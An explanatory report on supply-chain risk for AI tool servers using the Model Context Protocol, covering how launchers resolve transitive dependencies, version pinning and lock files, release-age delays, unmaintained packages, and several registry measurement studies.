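# Supply Chain Risks in AI Tool Servers: Transitive Dependencies, Unmaintained Packages, Dependency Confusion and Expired-Domain Takeover

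## How AI tool servers are installed and what they run

An AI tool server is a program that lets an AI application act on something outside itself, such as by reading a folder, querying a database or calling a web service. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Developers usually write only the code specific to their server's task and take the rest from public packages, which usually rely on other packages in turn. A tool server's supply chain is all of that outside code and the stores, accounts and domain names through which it reaches a user's machine. Supply chain risk is the chance that some part of this chain is broken, abandoned or under an attacker's control.

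MCP has three parts. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that connects to one server, so a host with five servers has five clients. When the language model picks a tool, the host passes the call to the right server and returns the result to the model.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Architecture* (2026), allows a server to be a local process or a remote service. The protocol's official overview gives an example of each. Claude Desktop starts the filesystem server on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs its server on its own platform, and hosts connect to it over HTTP.

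*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) treats an MCP server as a dependency of the host, meaning outside software that the host needs. The study examined 1,723 hosts on GitHub and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. For ordinary dependencies, a package manager reads such a list by fixed rules and works out which versions to install. MCP has no equivalent, and each host has its own conventions. Users may see only a few lines of configuration and never the server's code.

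### From a configuration entry to a running process

Take an invented server, `harbor-tides`, that looks up tide times and saves them in a folder of sailing notes. Its user adds this entry to the host's configuration file, in the form that the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tides": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "harbor-tides", "/Users/ana/Sailing"],
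      "env": { "TIDE_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

`harbor-tides` is a package, a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a manifest file that lists the other packages it needs. `npx` is a launcher, a command that fetches a package with its dependencies and runs it in one step. The last argument is the folder the server should work in, and the `env` block holds a key for the tide service. Claude Desktop runs this command whenever the user opens the application.

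npx begins with the name. According to the npm manual, it looks among the packages of the local project. If it finds no match there, it goes to a package registry, a public store from which anyone can install packages. The main ones are npm for JavaScript, which npx uses by default, and PyPI for Python. npx normally prompts the user before it installs anything, as a precaution against mistyped names, and the `-y` in the entry switches the prompt off. Leaving `-y` out would change little. npm assumes the answer "yes" whenever standard input is not a terminal, and a host needs the standard input of a local server for its own messages.

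The entry gives no version, so npx takes the release that the registry marks as latest. A user can pin the entry to one exact release by writing `harbor-tides@2.1.0`. According to Astral's *Tools*, the Python launcher uvx fetches the latest version on the first run, then reuses its cached copy until somebody clears or refreshes the cache. Two colleagues with identical entries can therefore run different releases for months, depending on when each first started the server.

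The manifest of `harbor-tides` lists the packages it needs, including `tide-client`, a direct dependency, with the version `^8.0.0`. This is a version range, which accepts any of several releases and lets the installer choose among them. Under the rules in *Read version ranges*, the caret admits every release from 8.0.0 up to but not including 9.0.0, while a tilde, as in `~3.23.0`, admits only releases that begin with 3.23. Developers get an open range unless they choose otherwise, because npm writes the caret by default when they save a dependency, as npm noted when it introduced its version calculator.

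`tide-client` in turn needs `retry-lite`, a small helper that repeats failed requests. This makes `retry-lite` a transitive dependency of `harbor-tides`. Neither the server's developer nor its user chose it, and they may never have heard of it. The dependency tree consists of all the packages that one installation brings in.

Developers can use a lock file, such as npm's *package-lock.json*, to record the exact version of every package in a dependency tree, so that later installations produce an identical tree. But this file is not published with the package, so someone who uses npx to run a pinned version of `harbor-tides` can still get a new version of `retry-lite`.

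npx then downloads the tree into a folder in npm's cache. At this point install scripts may run. An install script is a command that a package's manifest attaches to installation, often to compile code for the user's machine. npm used to run these scripts automatically for every package in the tree, so `retry-lite` could execute code before `harbor-tides` had even started. Version 12, released in July 2026, reversed the default: as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out, dependencies' scripts now run only if the user allows them. The same release stopped npm from fetching dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. Since an npx run has no project file in which to store approvals, the npm manual directs users to a command-line flag or a user-level setting.

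It is unclear how many machines have the new default. npm comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In a June 2026 request to the Node.js release team, npm (2026) listed the inclusion of version 12 in Node 24 and Node 26 as tentative. Machines with an older npm still run install scripts unless their owners have turned those scripts off.

Finally, the server starts. If the package declares a single command, npx runs it, and the host connects and requests the list of tools. `harbor-tides`, `tide-client` and `retry-lite` now run in one process, which limits how much the new npm default can protect tool servers. An attacker who can no longer use an install script can put the same code in a file that the server loads, and that code runs moments later because the launcher installs and starts the server in one step.

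### Where users find a server, and who checks it

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry holds only a description of where a server's code is, unlike a package registry such as npm, which holds the code itself. The MCP project opened the registry as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that the data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and it is still a preview. Each entry contains the server's name, the package or web address behind it, and instructions for running it, but no list of the server's dependencies. Under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules, publishers cannot change a version's entry after publishing it and must publish a new version instead.

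A registry entry may point to packages on npm, PyPI, NuGet (for .NET) or crates.io (for Rust), to container images, or to ready-built bundles in a format called MCPB. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* sets a separate check for each. For an npm package, the manifest must repeat the server's registered name. For an MCPB bundle, the entry must include a hash (a short fingerprint of the file). The registry does not verify the hash and leaves that to the client. Not every package type has a launcher. For example, a user installs a Rust server once, and the host then starts the compiled program by name.

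The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or domain that appears in the server's name. According to its documentation, the registry leaves code scanning to the package registries, which have their own scanners, and to "downstream aggregators", meaning the marketplaces and other catalogs that copy the registry's entries. Aggregators can add security checks, ratings or curation, but nothing requires them to.

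Hosts are supposed to read from these catalogs instead of the official registry. Some catalogs belong to host vendors, such as Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, and many are independent. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six sources. Two, npm and the marketplace Smithery, host the files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes that link to code elsewhere, usually on GitHub. Li and Gao found that a hostile or hijacked server can get into such a catalog because submissions are weakly vetted and no one keeps checking who owns a linked address. A listing in the official registry is decent evidence of who published a server, but very little evidence about the code and none about `retry-lite`.

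For a remote server, the configuration entry is just a web address. The operator chooses the packages, installs them on its own machines and can replace them at any time. The user sees only the available tools and their replies, and so cannot list, pin or scan the server's dependencies. Anthropic's catalog nonetheless advises users to prefer remote servers where their client supports them. This advice has some merit because a bad package on the operator's machine cannot read the user's disk, but it can still read whatever the host sends, including any access token for the user's accounts.

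### What a local server can reach

A local server runs under the user's own account and, according to the official guide, can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The folder in the example entry is just an argument passed to `harbor-tides`, which stays within that folder if its developer wrote it properly. modelcontextprotocol.info's *Connect to local MCP servers* calls such a list of paths "an implementation agreement, not an operating-system sandbox". Code in `retry-lite` can ignore the list. Unless the host or the user has set up a sandbox, that code can open the user's SSH keys, saved cloud credentials and private documents, read `TIDE_API_KEY` and the process's other environment variables, and send all of it over the network.

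Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. It does require hosts that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get their approval. This helps users catch a suspicious command but does almost nothing against a bad dependency, because `npx -y harbor-tides` looks the same whichever release of `retry-lite` it installs.

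Approval of individual tool calls has the same gap. Only 37.2% of the hosts that Majeed and colleagues studied require the user to approve a tool before it runs. Even in those hosts, approval covers only the calls that the model makes through the protocol, so no dialog appears for code that runs when the server loads a package. A thirty-line helper package three levels down the dependency tree therefore has the same access as the server itself.

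### Flawed, unmaintained and hostile packages

People use "vulnerable" for several conditions that call for different responses. Suppose that something is wrong with `retry-lite`.

The package may contain an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, it might mishandle a malformed reply, which would let whoever controls the tide service run a command on the user's machine. The attacker has to reach the flaw through `harbor-tides`, which may never use that part of the package. The usual remedy is to update to a release that fixes the flaw.

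A package that `tide-client` depends on may be unmaintained, meaning that nobody can be expected to fix a newly found flaw. Such a package can work perfectly for years and contain no known mistakes. If a flaw is found, no update will come, so the developers of `tide-client` have to replace the package or maintain their own copy.

A package may also be hostile because someone has deliberately put harmful code in it. The attacker may have published it that way or taken over a previously legitimate package. The harmful code runs when the package loads, even if the server has no mistakes and receives no malformed reply. As well as removing the package, the user has to replace every credential that the process could have read.

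Li and Gao draw a similar distinction, reserving "security vulnerability" for concrete, exploitable flaws and treating the hijacking of a server as a separate kind of attack. The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Updating promptly is the best answer to a flaw, but it also exposes users to hostile releases sooner. A tool that searches for known flaws may not flag an abandoned package or a hostile one that nobody has reported yet.

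### The August 2026 census of the MCP registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) gives the fullest count of servers in the official registry, based on a download of every entry in August 2026. The snapshot held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of these records, 73.1% declare packages and 35.9% declare remote addresses, so some declare both. There were usable GitHub addresses for 17,190 servers, but 2,548 servers pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 servers, 66.3% of the registry.

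The study used a scanner to search the code for 31 text patterns in eight classes, including hidden instructions in tool descriptions, servers open to the network without a login, and unpinned dependencies. The scanner read at most 40 files per repository and skipped tests and demos. Kraishan also took the 8,900 servers with more than one published version and compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the previous version.

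Kraishan also checked a sample of 294 scanner findings by hand and found that 56% were real. The share was 93% for unpinned dependencies but only 17% for command injection, where a pattern match doesn't show whether dangerous input ever reaches the command. Kraishan used these shares to scale down the prevalence of each type of finding. One person did all the labeling, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured.

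The servers are generally new and little known. The median server has one GitHub star, which users give to show interest in a project, and 7,156 servers have none. Developers are still active, and the median repository had received a change within about 16 days of the snapshot.

The census is large, but Kraishan did not install or run the servers, which limits what it can show about dependencies. The scanner could read in a manifest that `harbor-tides` accepts a range of versions of `tide-client`, but not which version of `retry-lite` a user would get on a given day. It also read source code from GitHub, whereas npx and uvx normally install the package that the developer uploaded to npm or PyPI, which may differ from the code on GitHub.

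## Transitive dependencies and what a version pin leaves open

A pin such as `harbor-tides@2.1.0` fixes only the server's own code. The installer still selects the rest of the dependency tree from version ranges, a process called dependency resolution.

### How version ranges become a dependency tree

npm begins with the manifest of `harbor-tides` 2.1.0, which lists `tide-client` with the range `^8.0.0`. It fetches the list of `tide-client` releases, discards those outside the range and takes the newest of the rest, say 8.3.1. It then reads the manifest of that release, finds `retry-lite` with the range `^1.4.0`, and does the same again. The process ends when every package in the tree has everything that its manifest lists.

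When two packages depend on the same third package and their version ranges overlap, npm looks for one copy that suits both. If the ranges don't overlap, it installs two versions side by side. Finding the tree with the fewest duplicates is NP-complete, as He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) point out in *Pinning Is Futile*, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. npm therefore uses rules of thumb. A Python environment holds only one version of each package, so a Python installer has to find a version that fits every range or stop with an error.

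The outcome depends on the date. Suppose that Ana starts the pinned server on a Monday and her launcher rebuilds the tree a week later (all names and numbers are invented):

| Package | Declared version | First Monday | Second Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| `harbor-tides` | 2.1.0, pinned | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 |
| `tide-client` | `^8.0.0` | 8.3.1 | 8.4.0 |
| `retry-lite` | `^1.4.0` | 1.4.2 | 1.4.3 |
| `lunar-drift` | `^2.0.0` | absent | 2.1.4 |

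`lunar-drift` appears in the second tree because the developer of `tide-client` started using it in release 8.4.0. A rebuild can therefore add packages from people whose code was not in the tree when Ana first looked at the server, even though her configuration and the server's version number have not changed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, found by accident that reinstalling a server at the same version can change its tools' replies. They recorded the replies of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then repeated the same requests at intervals over eleven weeks, with the server versions unchanged. Early in the study they had to reinstall four servers from npm at the recorded versions, and three tools then gave different replies. The software development kit (SDK) beneath these servers accepts two major versions of a library that checks input, and the reinstallation had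 picked a new release of that library.

The changes were harmless because they affected only the wording of error messages. The team had not recorded the original dependency trees, so nobody can tell which release the new one replaced. Four other tools also changed their replies during the study, but Chen and colleagues trace those changes to live weather data and a remote documentation service.

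### Pinning a server and locking its tree

Developers can pin every direct dependency to an exact version in the manifest. This controls one more level of the dependency tree but nothing below it. He et al. simulated a year of installations for a large sample of npm projects and found that such pins did not reduce exposure to malicious updates. The pins increased exposure in projects with 498 or more dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories studied. An exact pin can prevent two dependents from sharing one copy of a package, so npm installs another copy and the tree grows. Most tool servers probably have too few dependencies for this increase to matter, but pinning direct dependencies alone is unlikely to protect them much.

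A lock file pins the version of every package in the dependency tree, but only if the installer reads it. Developers cannot publish *package-lock.json* with an npm package, but they can publish *npm-shrinkwrap.json*, which has the same format. The npm manual recommends publishing this file for command-line tools and background services, and strongly discourages it for libraries, because it would take control of transitive dependency updates away from the library's users. An MCP server is a program that people run, so the recommendation applies to it.

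Wider use of published locks could substantially reduce the spread of malicious updates. He and colleagues estimate that pinning exact dependency versions in 100 well-chosen npm packages would cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The cut could reach 75% if npm let those packages pass their whole pinned dependency trees on to the projects that use them.

Python has no counterpart to the shrinkwrap file. A proposal on the Python developers' forum, *Pre-PEP*, would put a lock file inside the package that users download. It also describes a workaround that developers can use now, which is to add the exact version of every package in the tree to the declared dependencies when building a release.

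Without that workaround, users of a Python server may get no benefit from its lock file. According to Astral, uv keeps an ordinary project on the versions in its lock file until someone requests an upgrade. But uvx runs tools outside any project. Astral describes it as nearly equivalent to `uv run --no-project`, so a lock file in the server's source repository has no effect. The developer may test every change against a different dependency tree from the one users run.

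A user who wants the locked tree has to install it before the host starts the server. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* describes a method for Python in which pip installs each package at the recorded version and aborts if a hash does not match. Without the option `--no-deps`, pip may also install packages that the lock file omits. The host's configuration then names the installed program instead of a launcher. A container image pinned by its hash has much the same effect, because the packages are already inside it.

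### Corelight's pinned server

The best measurement of how a pinned server's dependencies change comes from Corelight, a network security company. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports what James Lagermann, Corelight's director of technical alliances, found when he examined an administrator's workstation in the company's lab.

AI coding assistants on the workstation started their MCP servers with uvx. Every configuration entry named an exact release tag, PyPI version or Git commit. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for JSON Web Tokens (a common format for login credentials) and the MCP SDK.

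One community server came with a lock file that included hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the package's declared dependencies, so each rebuild resolved roughly 60 packages from PyPI again. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a cached environment, but 19 separate builds of that one pinned version had accumulated in the cache, roughly one every two days.

These servers, and so all the packages in them, had a lot of access. In one week the servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security logs.

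Lagermann also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogs and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. This category covers both servers whose packages can change between launches and container images that keep the same packages until someone rebuilds them.

Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, switching off update checks and starting the program directly. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the list from installation day.

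When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were security-sensitive. The old versions presumably came from the project's lock file, which its developers had not updated.

One lab's results show that a pinned server can change without anyone editing its configuration, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Corelight's rebuild rate is puzzling because Astral says the uvx cache lasts until somebody clears or refreshes it, and Zorz gives no cause for the rebuilds. Other machines may rebuild far less often. The 35 servers were also not a random sample. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one affected server, but did not say how many he had talked to.

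A changed package does not necessarily mean an attack. Zorz reports no malicious release among the 23, and most of the changes were probably routine updates.

### Why the published figures differ

Kraishan's census of the MCP registry appears to contradict Corelight's figure of 23 of 35, or 66%. Kraishan found unpinned dependencies in 425 of 14,353 servers, or 2.96%, and about 2.8% after correcting for false alarms.

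The two figures measure different things. Kraishan's scanner searched manifests for dependencies with an unconstrained version. An ordinary range such as `^8.0.0` has a lower and an upper limit, so it should not count as unconstrained. If it did, the total would be much higher, since npm adds a caret by default. Lagermann looked at what happens when somebody follows the installation instructions, where an ordinary range is enough to let the dependency tree change.

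*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub repositories with settings for AI coding agents. Of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 260 (24.5%) started at least one package without specifying its version.

| Measurement | Condition counted | Share | Does `harbor-tides@2.1.0` count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | A dependency in the server's manifest has no version limit | About 2.8% of 14,353 servers | No |
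| Kapner and colleagues | The user's configuration names no version of the server | 24.5% of 1,063 setups | No |
| Corelight, in Zorz | The recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry | 66% of 35 servers | Yes |

Corelight's measure is the relevant one for whether a server's dependency tree can change, although its sample is small. Version ranges are the norm on npm, and neither npx nor uvx reads the lock file in a server's source repository. The true share among servers started with these launchers could well be above 66%, but nobody has measured it on a representative sample.

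### How small risks add up across a tree

Each package in a tree is another chance for something to go wrong. As an illustration, take a tree of 69 packages, the size of Corelight's server, and suppose that each has a 0.1% chance per year of an attacker publishing a bad release. The 0.1% is an invented figure. The chance that at least one package is hit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{69} \approx 0.067,$$

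or about 6.7% a year. The formula assumes independence, meaning that an attack on one package makes an attack on another neither more nor less likely.

On npm, the same people publish many packages, so a few maintainer accounts can affect much of the registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) analyzed npm's dependency network up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting around 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. Together, 20 maintainer accounts could affect more than half of all npm packages, directly or through dependencies, and 391 accounts could each affect more than 10,000 packages.

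Suppose attackers take over maintainer accounts instead of single packages. At the ratio of packages to maintainers that Zimmermann and colleagues found, 69 packages would belong to about 34 maintainers. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over each year and every package has one maintainer, the yearly chance of at least one bad release falls to about 3.3%. The expected number of bad packages is still 0.069 a year, so incidents are rarer but each affects about two packages.

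The independence assumption therefore overstates the chance of an incident for a user with one server. But two other factors raise the estimate. Popular packages tend to have several maintainers (2.83 on average among the top 5,000), and an attacker needs to compromise only one of their accounts. Attackers also have good reason to choose widely used packages, which are the most likely to be in any given dependency tree.

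Shared dependencies matter more to an organization with many servers. If twenty servers all use the same web library, one stolen account can compromise all of them on the same day. The MCP SDK is an obvious example of a shared dependency.

The data are old and cover only npm. The registry grew from 676,539 packages at the end of the study period to more than 3 million by September 2024, so the exact shares have surely changed. PyPI may also differ.

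### Following, freezing or delaying releases

A bad release does damage only if an installer fetches it before the registry removes it. How likely that is depends on the user's update policy, which also determines how soon security fixes arrive.

The simplest policy is to follow new releases, as uvx did on Corelight's workstation. Suppose a bad release is available for 3 hours and the launcher rebuilds the tree every 48 hours, roughly Corelight's pace. If the release appears at a random point in that cycle, there is a 3/48, or about 6%, chance that a rebuild falls within those 3 hours. With the invented 0.1% rate and the independence assumption, the 69-package tree has about a 0.4% chance per year of installing a bad release.

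The result depends on how often the launcher resolves the tree. At 162 starts a week, a setup without a cache would resolve it about once an hour on average, so a 3-hour window during working hours would almost always include at least one resolution. But with a cache, a bad release that gets in stays on the machine until the next rebuild, even if the registry has already deleted the package.

Following new releases does deliver fixes quickly. If the developer of `retry-lite` fixes a flaw, Ana gets the fix at the next rebuild without doing anything, as long as the fixed version is within the accepted range.

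Freezing versions removes almost all exposure to new bad releases but also blocks fixes. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes a recent example. Users of the official Git server can restrict it to one folder, but until release 2026.10.28 a nested `.git` file let it work outside that folder. Anyone with a frozen or cached older copy still has the flaw.

Such flaws are often deeper in the tree, where a user is less likely to hear of them. The security vendor Bindfort's audit of 31 MCP packages, *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*, recorded 1 finding in the packages themselves and 69 in their installed trees. Only 11 of the 31 trees had any findings, and Bindfort did not establish that each flaw was exploitable. A user who watches only for new versions of the server would still miss nearly all of these findings.

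Someone has to keep a frozen server up to date. Lagermann told Zorz that his team checks its own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning. That cuts the wait for a known fix to about a day, but few people who install a tool server for personal use will do the same.

The third policy is to accept a release only after it has been public for some days, so that others have time to discover an attack. Developers call this a cooldown or minimum release age. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply chain attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have blocked most of the attacks. Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and an attacker who knows about the delay can write code that stays inactive for the first week.

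A delay also protects users only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security companies already do this, and npm now scans packages when developers publish them, according to *package manager trends* (2026). So the benefit doesn't depend entirely on less cautious users falling victim first.

The same delay also applies to fixes. A user with a seven-day rule would have received the Git server's October 28 repair on November 4 at the earliest. Delays can also add up. Suppose `tide-client` and `harbor-tides` use exact pins, and each developer waits seven days before adopting a new release. A fix to `retry-lite` then takes two weeks to reach a new release of `harbor-tides`, and Ana's own delay adds a third week. With ranges at both levels, only Ana's seven-day wait applies.

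The next table applies the same arithmetic to a bad release that stays up for 3 hours and one that stays up for 10 days. It assumes that the bad release is within the accepted version range and that no newer release replaces it.

| Policy | Chance of installing a 3-hour bad release | Chance of installing a 10-day bad release | Wait for a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, rebuilding every 48 hours | 6% | 100% | Up to 2 days |
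| Freeze, renewing the lock every 30 days | 0.4% | 33% | Up to 30 days |
| Delay by 7 days, rebuilding every 48 hours | 0% | 100% | 7 to 9 days |
| Freeze for 30 days and delay by 7 | 0% | 10% | 7 to 37 days |

A delay works very well against attacks caught quickly but does little against those that outlast it. Freezing helps with both, though fixes arrive much later. For a server with access to a firewall, the evidence supports the last row, as long as someone checks for published flaws and makes an exception when a fix is urgent. For a server that looks up tide times, a delay alone is a reasonable compromise because it needs hardly any attention.

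### Which installers can delay new releases

Most JavaScript and Python installers now have a minimum release age setting, and nearly all of them added it after the summer of 2025. The dates and settings below come mainly from *package managers need to cool down*. The pnpm default comes from *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* by mcollina, who considers 24 hours enough to avoid most attacks.

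| Installer | Setting | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| npm, which includes npx | `min-release-age` | Since February 2026 (version 11.10.0) |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | Since September 2025; one day by default from version 11 |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | Since September 2025 |
| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge` | Since October 2025 |
| uv, which includes uvx | `exclude-newer` | Accepts a number of days since December 2025 |
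| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Fixed dates since January 2026; a number of days from version 26.1 |
| Poetry | `solver.min-release-age` | From version 2.4.0 |
| Cargo, for Rust | `min-publish-age` | Only in experimental builds, since August 2026 |
| NuGet, for .NET | None | Open request |

Exceptions for security fixes are less convenient. npm, pnpm and Yarn let users exempt packages by name, and uv lets them set a different cutoff for a package, but users have to know that a fix exists. *package manager trends* lists only three tools that lift the delay automatically when somebody publishes a security advisory: Hex (an installer for the Elixir language) and the update services Dependabot and Renovate.

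Since August 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited three days after a version's release before proposing it. Few projects had chosen a delay before then. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and identified 135 that had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026. Among projects that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days.

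These delays protect the developer's project but may not protect the people who install the server. Even if the developer of `harbor-tides` waits a week before updating the lock file, Ana's launcher can still fetch a release of `retry-lite` that is ten minutes old unless her own installer also enforces a delay.

She also needs a package manager version that supports the minimum-age setting. According to *package manager trends*, investigators of an attack on Nx, a set of build tools, noted that an old copy of pnpm had ignored this setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error when they find a setting they do not recognize, but an older copy can skip the delay without warning.

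## Unmaintained packages

Delaying or freezing updates only changes when a fix arrives. An unmaintained package won't get a fix, and a dependency tree frozen for safety just gets older. Unmaintained packages are hard to identify because public records cover only past activity, which doesn't establish whether anyone would fix a flaw found tomorrow.

### Five states that people call "abandoned"

| State | Meaning | Public signal | Would anyone fix a new flaw? |
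|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | The author advises against using the package | A notice in the package registry | Sometimes, while users move away |
| Archived | The owner has closed the project to changes | A read-only repository or a notice on PyPI | Very unlikely |
| Dormant | Nothing has happened for a long time | The dates of the last commit and release | Unknown |
| Orphaned | Nobody can reach an owner who could publish a fix | A deleted account or unanswered reports | Only in somebody else's copy |
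| Finished | The package is small and stable and needs no releases | At best, a note from the author | Usually, if the author still answers |

The states overlap. An author may archive a finished package, for example, and a deprecated package may later lose its owner.

A deprecation notice is clear, but users may never see it. npm prints the notice during installation, and a host that runs npx in the background may not show that output. Sources can also disagree about whether a notice exists. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) lists the PostgreSQL server, one of the MCP project's example reference servers, as deprecated from July 10, 2025. But Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* (2026) reports that the server's npm page did not mention the archiving. In May 2026, a developer called wei suggested that the project add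 deprecation notices to six of its npm packages, including this one.

An archive notice is a more definite sign that a package is unmaintained, but it may not appear in the repository the package links to. The MCP project used to keep 20 reference servers in one GitHub repository. In 2025 it moved 13 of them to a separate archive and kept maintaining the other seven in the original repository. PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server* still lists the original repository as the source of the archived SQLite server. An automated checker that follows this link will find an active project, although none of the activity concerns SQLite. An archive notice can also make a server look abandoned when it is still maintained. The Slack server is on the archived list, but according to Model Context Protocol, the company Zencoder now maintains it.

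Dormancy is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a finished package can go as long without a release as an abandoned one. Snyk's *sqlite-mcp* rates the package of that name inactive, partly because it had no new PyPI release in twelve months. lastseen.dev's *lastseen-mcp* sorts packages into alive, dormant, abandoned, archived and deleted, but has no category for finished packages.

The evidence that a package is orphaned is usually that something is missing, and there may be an innocent reason. The six packages on wei's list had no repository link, but it is easy to work out that the MCP project owns them. A package can also appear to have a reachable owner when the maintainer's email domain has lapsed, leaving the account open to takeover.

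### A quiet utility and a busy server

Release history alone doesn't show whether a package is still maintained. Suppose `retry-lite`, a thirty-line package with no dependencies, has had no release for three years. Any checker that goes by dates will classify it as dormant. The package is finished and still maintained if its author answered a bug report last month, but orphaned if reports have gone unanswered for a year and emails bounce.

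Often nobody has reported anything, so there is no reply from the author to judge by. The developer of `tide-client` could then write to the author, or copy the thirty lines into `tide-client` and take responsibility for them. Copying is sensible for a helper this small, but not for a cryptography library.

A hypothetical server, `star-charts`, has a scheduled job that commits an updated table of star positions to its repository every night. The developer left fourteen months ago and has not answered a security report since. The server passes every test based on recent commits, but it is an orphan because nobody can be expected to fix a flaw in it.

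Automation can produce releases as well as commits. Kraishan found one server in the MCP registry with 1,159 published versions. According to PyPI's record, a schedule triggered the last release of the SQLite server. A person's recent reply to a bug report is therefore better evidence of maintenance than a recent commit or release.

### How many MCP servers are unmaintained

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 16,950 distinct server entries from six marketplaces and discarded 8,890 of them (52.4%) as invalid or low-value. They analyzed the remaining 8,060 servers and 341 clients, a total of 8,401 projects. The finding that over half were invalid or low-value therefore applies to the raw listings, not to the 8,401 projects.

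Their filter excluded four kinds of project:

- placeholders with an empty description and only an initial commit
- forks (copies of a repository) with no commits of their own
- copies of a template
- projects whose last commit was more than twelve months old

The filter also flagged entries for review if they had fewer than five source files or no documentation, so it could easily flag a small, finished server. The team checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter detected invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

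Only the twelve-month rule concerns abandonment, and it can't have excluded many real MCP servers. The team finished collecting data on September 12, 2025, less than ten months after Anthropic released MCP, so no server written for MCP could have been idle for a year. Most of the discarded entries were presumably placeholders, forks and templates, which were never working servers.

The same dates also cast doubt on Guo and colleagues' finding that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for more than a year. Their own filter should have removed these servers, and MCP was too new for any server to have been inactive that long. The marketplaces may have linked to older projects, or the dates may be wrong. Either way, the figure is not a usable estimate of abandoned MCP servers.

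A second study from 2025, by Hasan and colleagues, gives a much healthier picture. According to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the study covered 1,899 open-source servers, and a filter of ten GitHub stars, used to exclude toy projects, left 583 repositories. The servers had more commits per week than traditional open-source projects and comparable maintainability problems, such as code smells (patterns that make code harder to change). Popular projects are more likely to be active, so these results are weak evidence about the mostly obscure servers in the MCP registry.

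Kraishan's census used logistic regression to test whether maintenance predicts security. The regression estimated how each characteristic related to the odds that a server had at least one high-severity finding from the scanner, holding the other characteristics constant. Of the scanned servers, 1,599 (11%) had such a finding. In 1,373 of them, the scanner found signs that the server was open to the network without a login.

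| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code change in the last 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Archived repository | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Recently maintained servers had slightly higher odds of a serious finding, but the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a moderate harm. For archived repositories, the interval only just excludes 1. If a server's baseline chance of a serious finding is 11%, multiplying the odds by 1.52 raises it to about 16%.

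Maintenance still matters, but it matters most after somebody reports a flaw, and the scanner only checked each server's own code for weaknesses on one day. Most of the servers were also new and recently updated, so there were probably few neglected ones to compare. The 180-day test would also count `star-charts` as maintained.

Archiving is a deliberate act by the owner, which may be why it is more clearly associated with findings. Owners may archive code they know is weak, or weaknesses may remain because work has stopped, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

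The three studies' results are compatible because they cover different groups: all marketplace listings, servers with some popularity, and servers in a young official registry. None of the studies measures how many owners would ignore a security report. They also cover only the servers themselves, so the share of unmaintained packages deeper in the dependency trees remains unknown.

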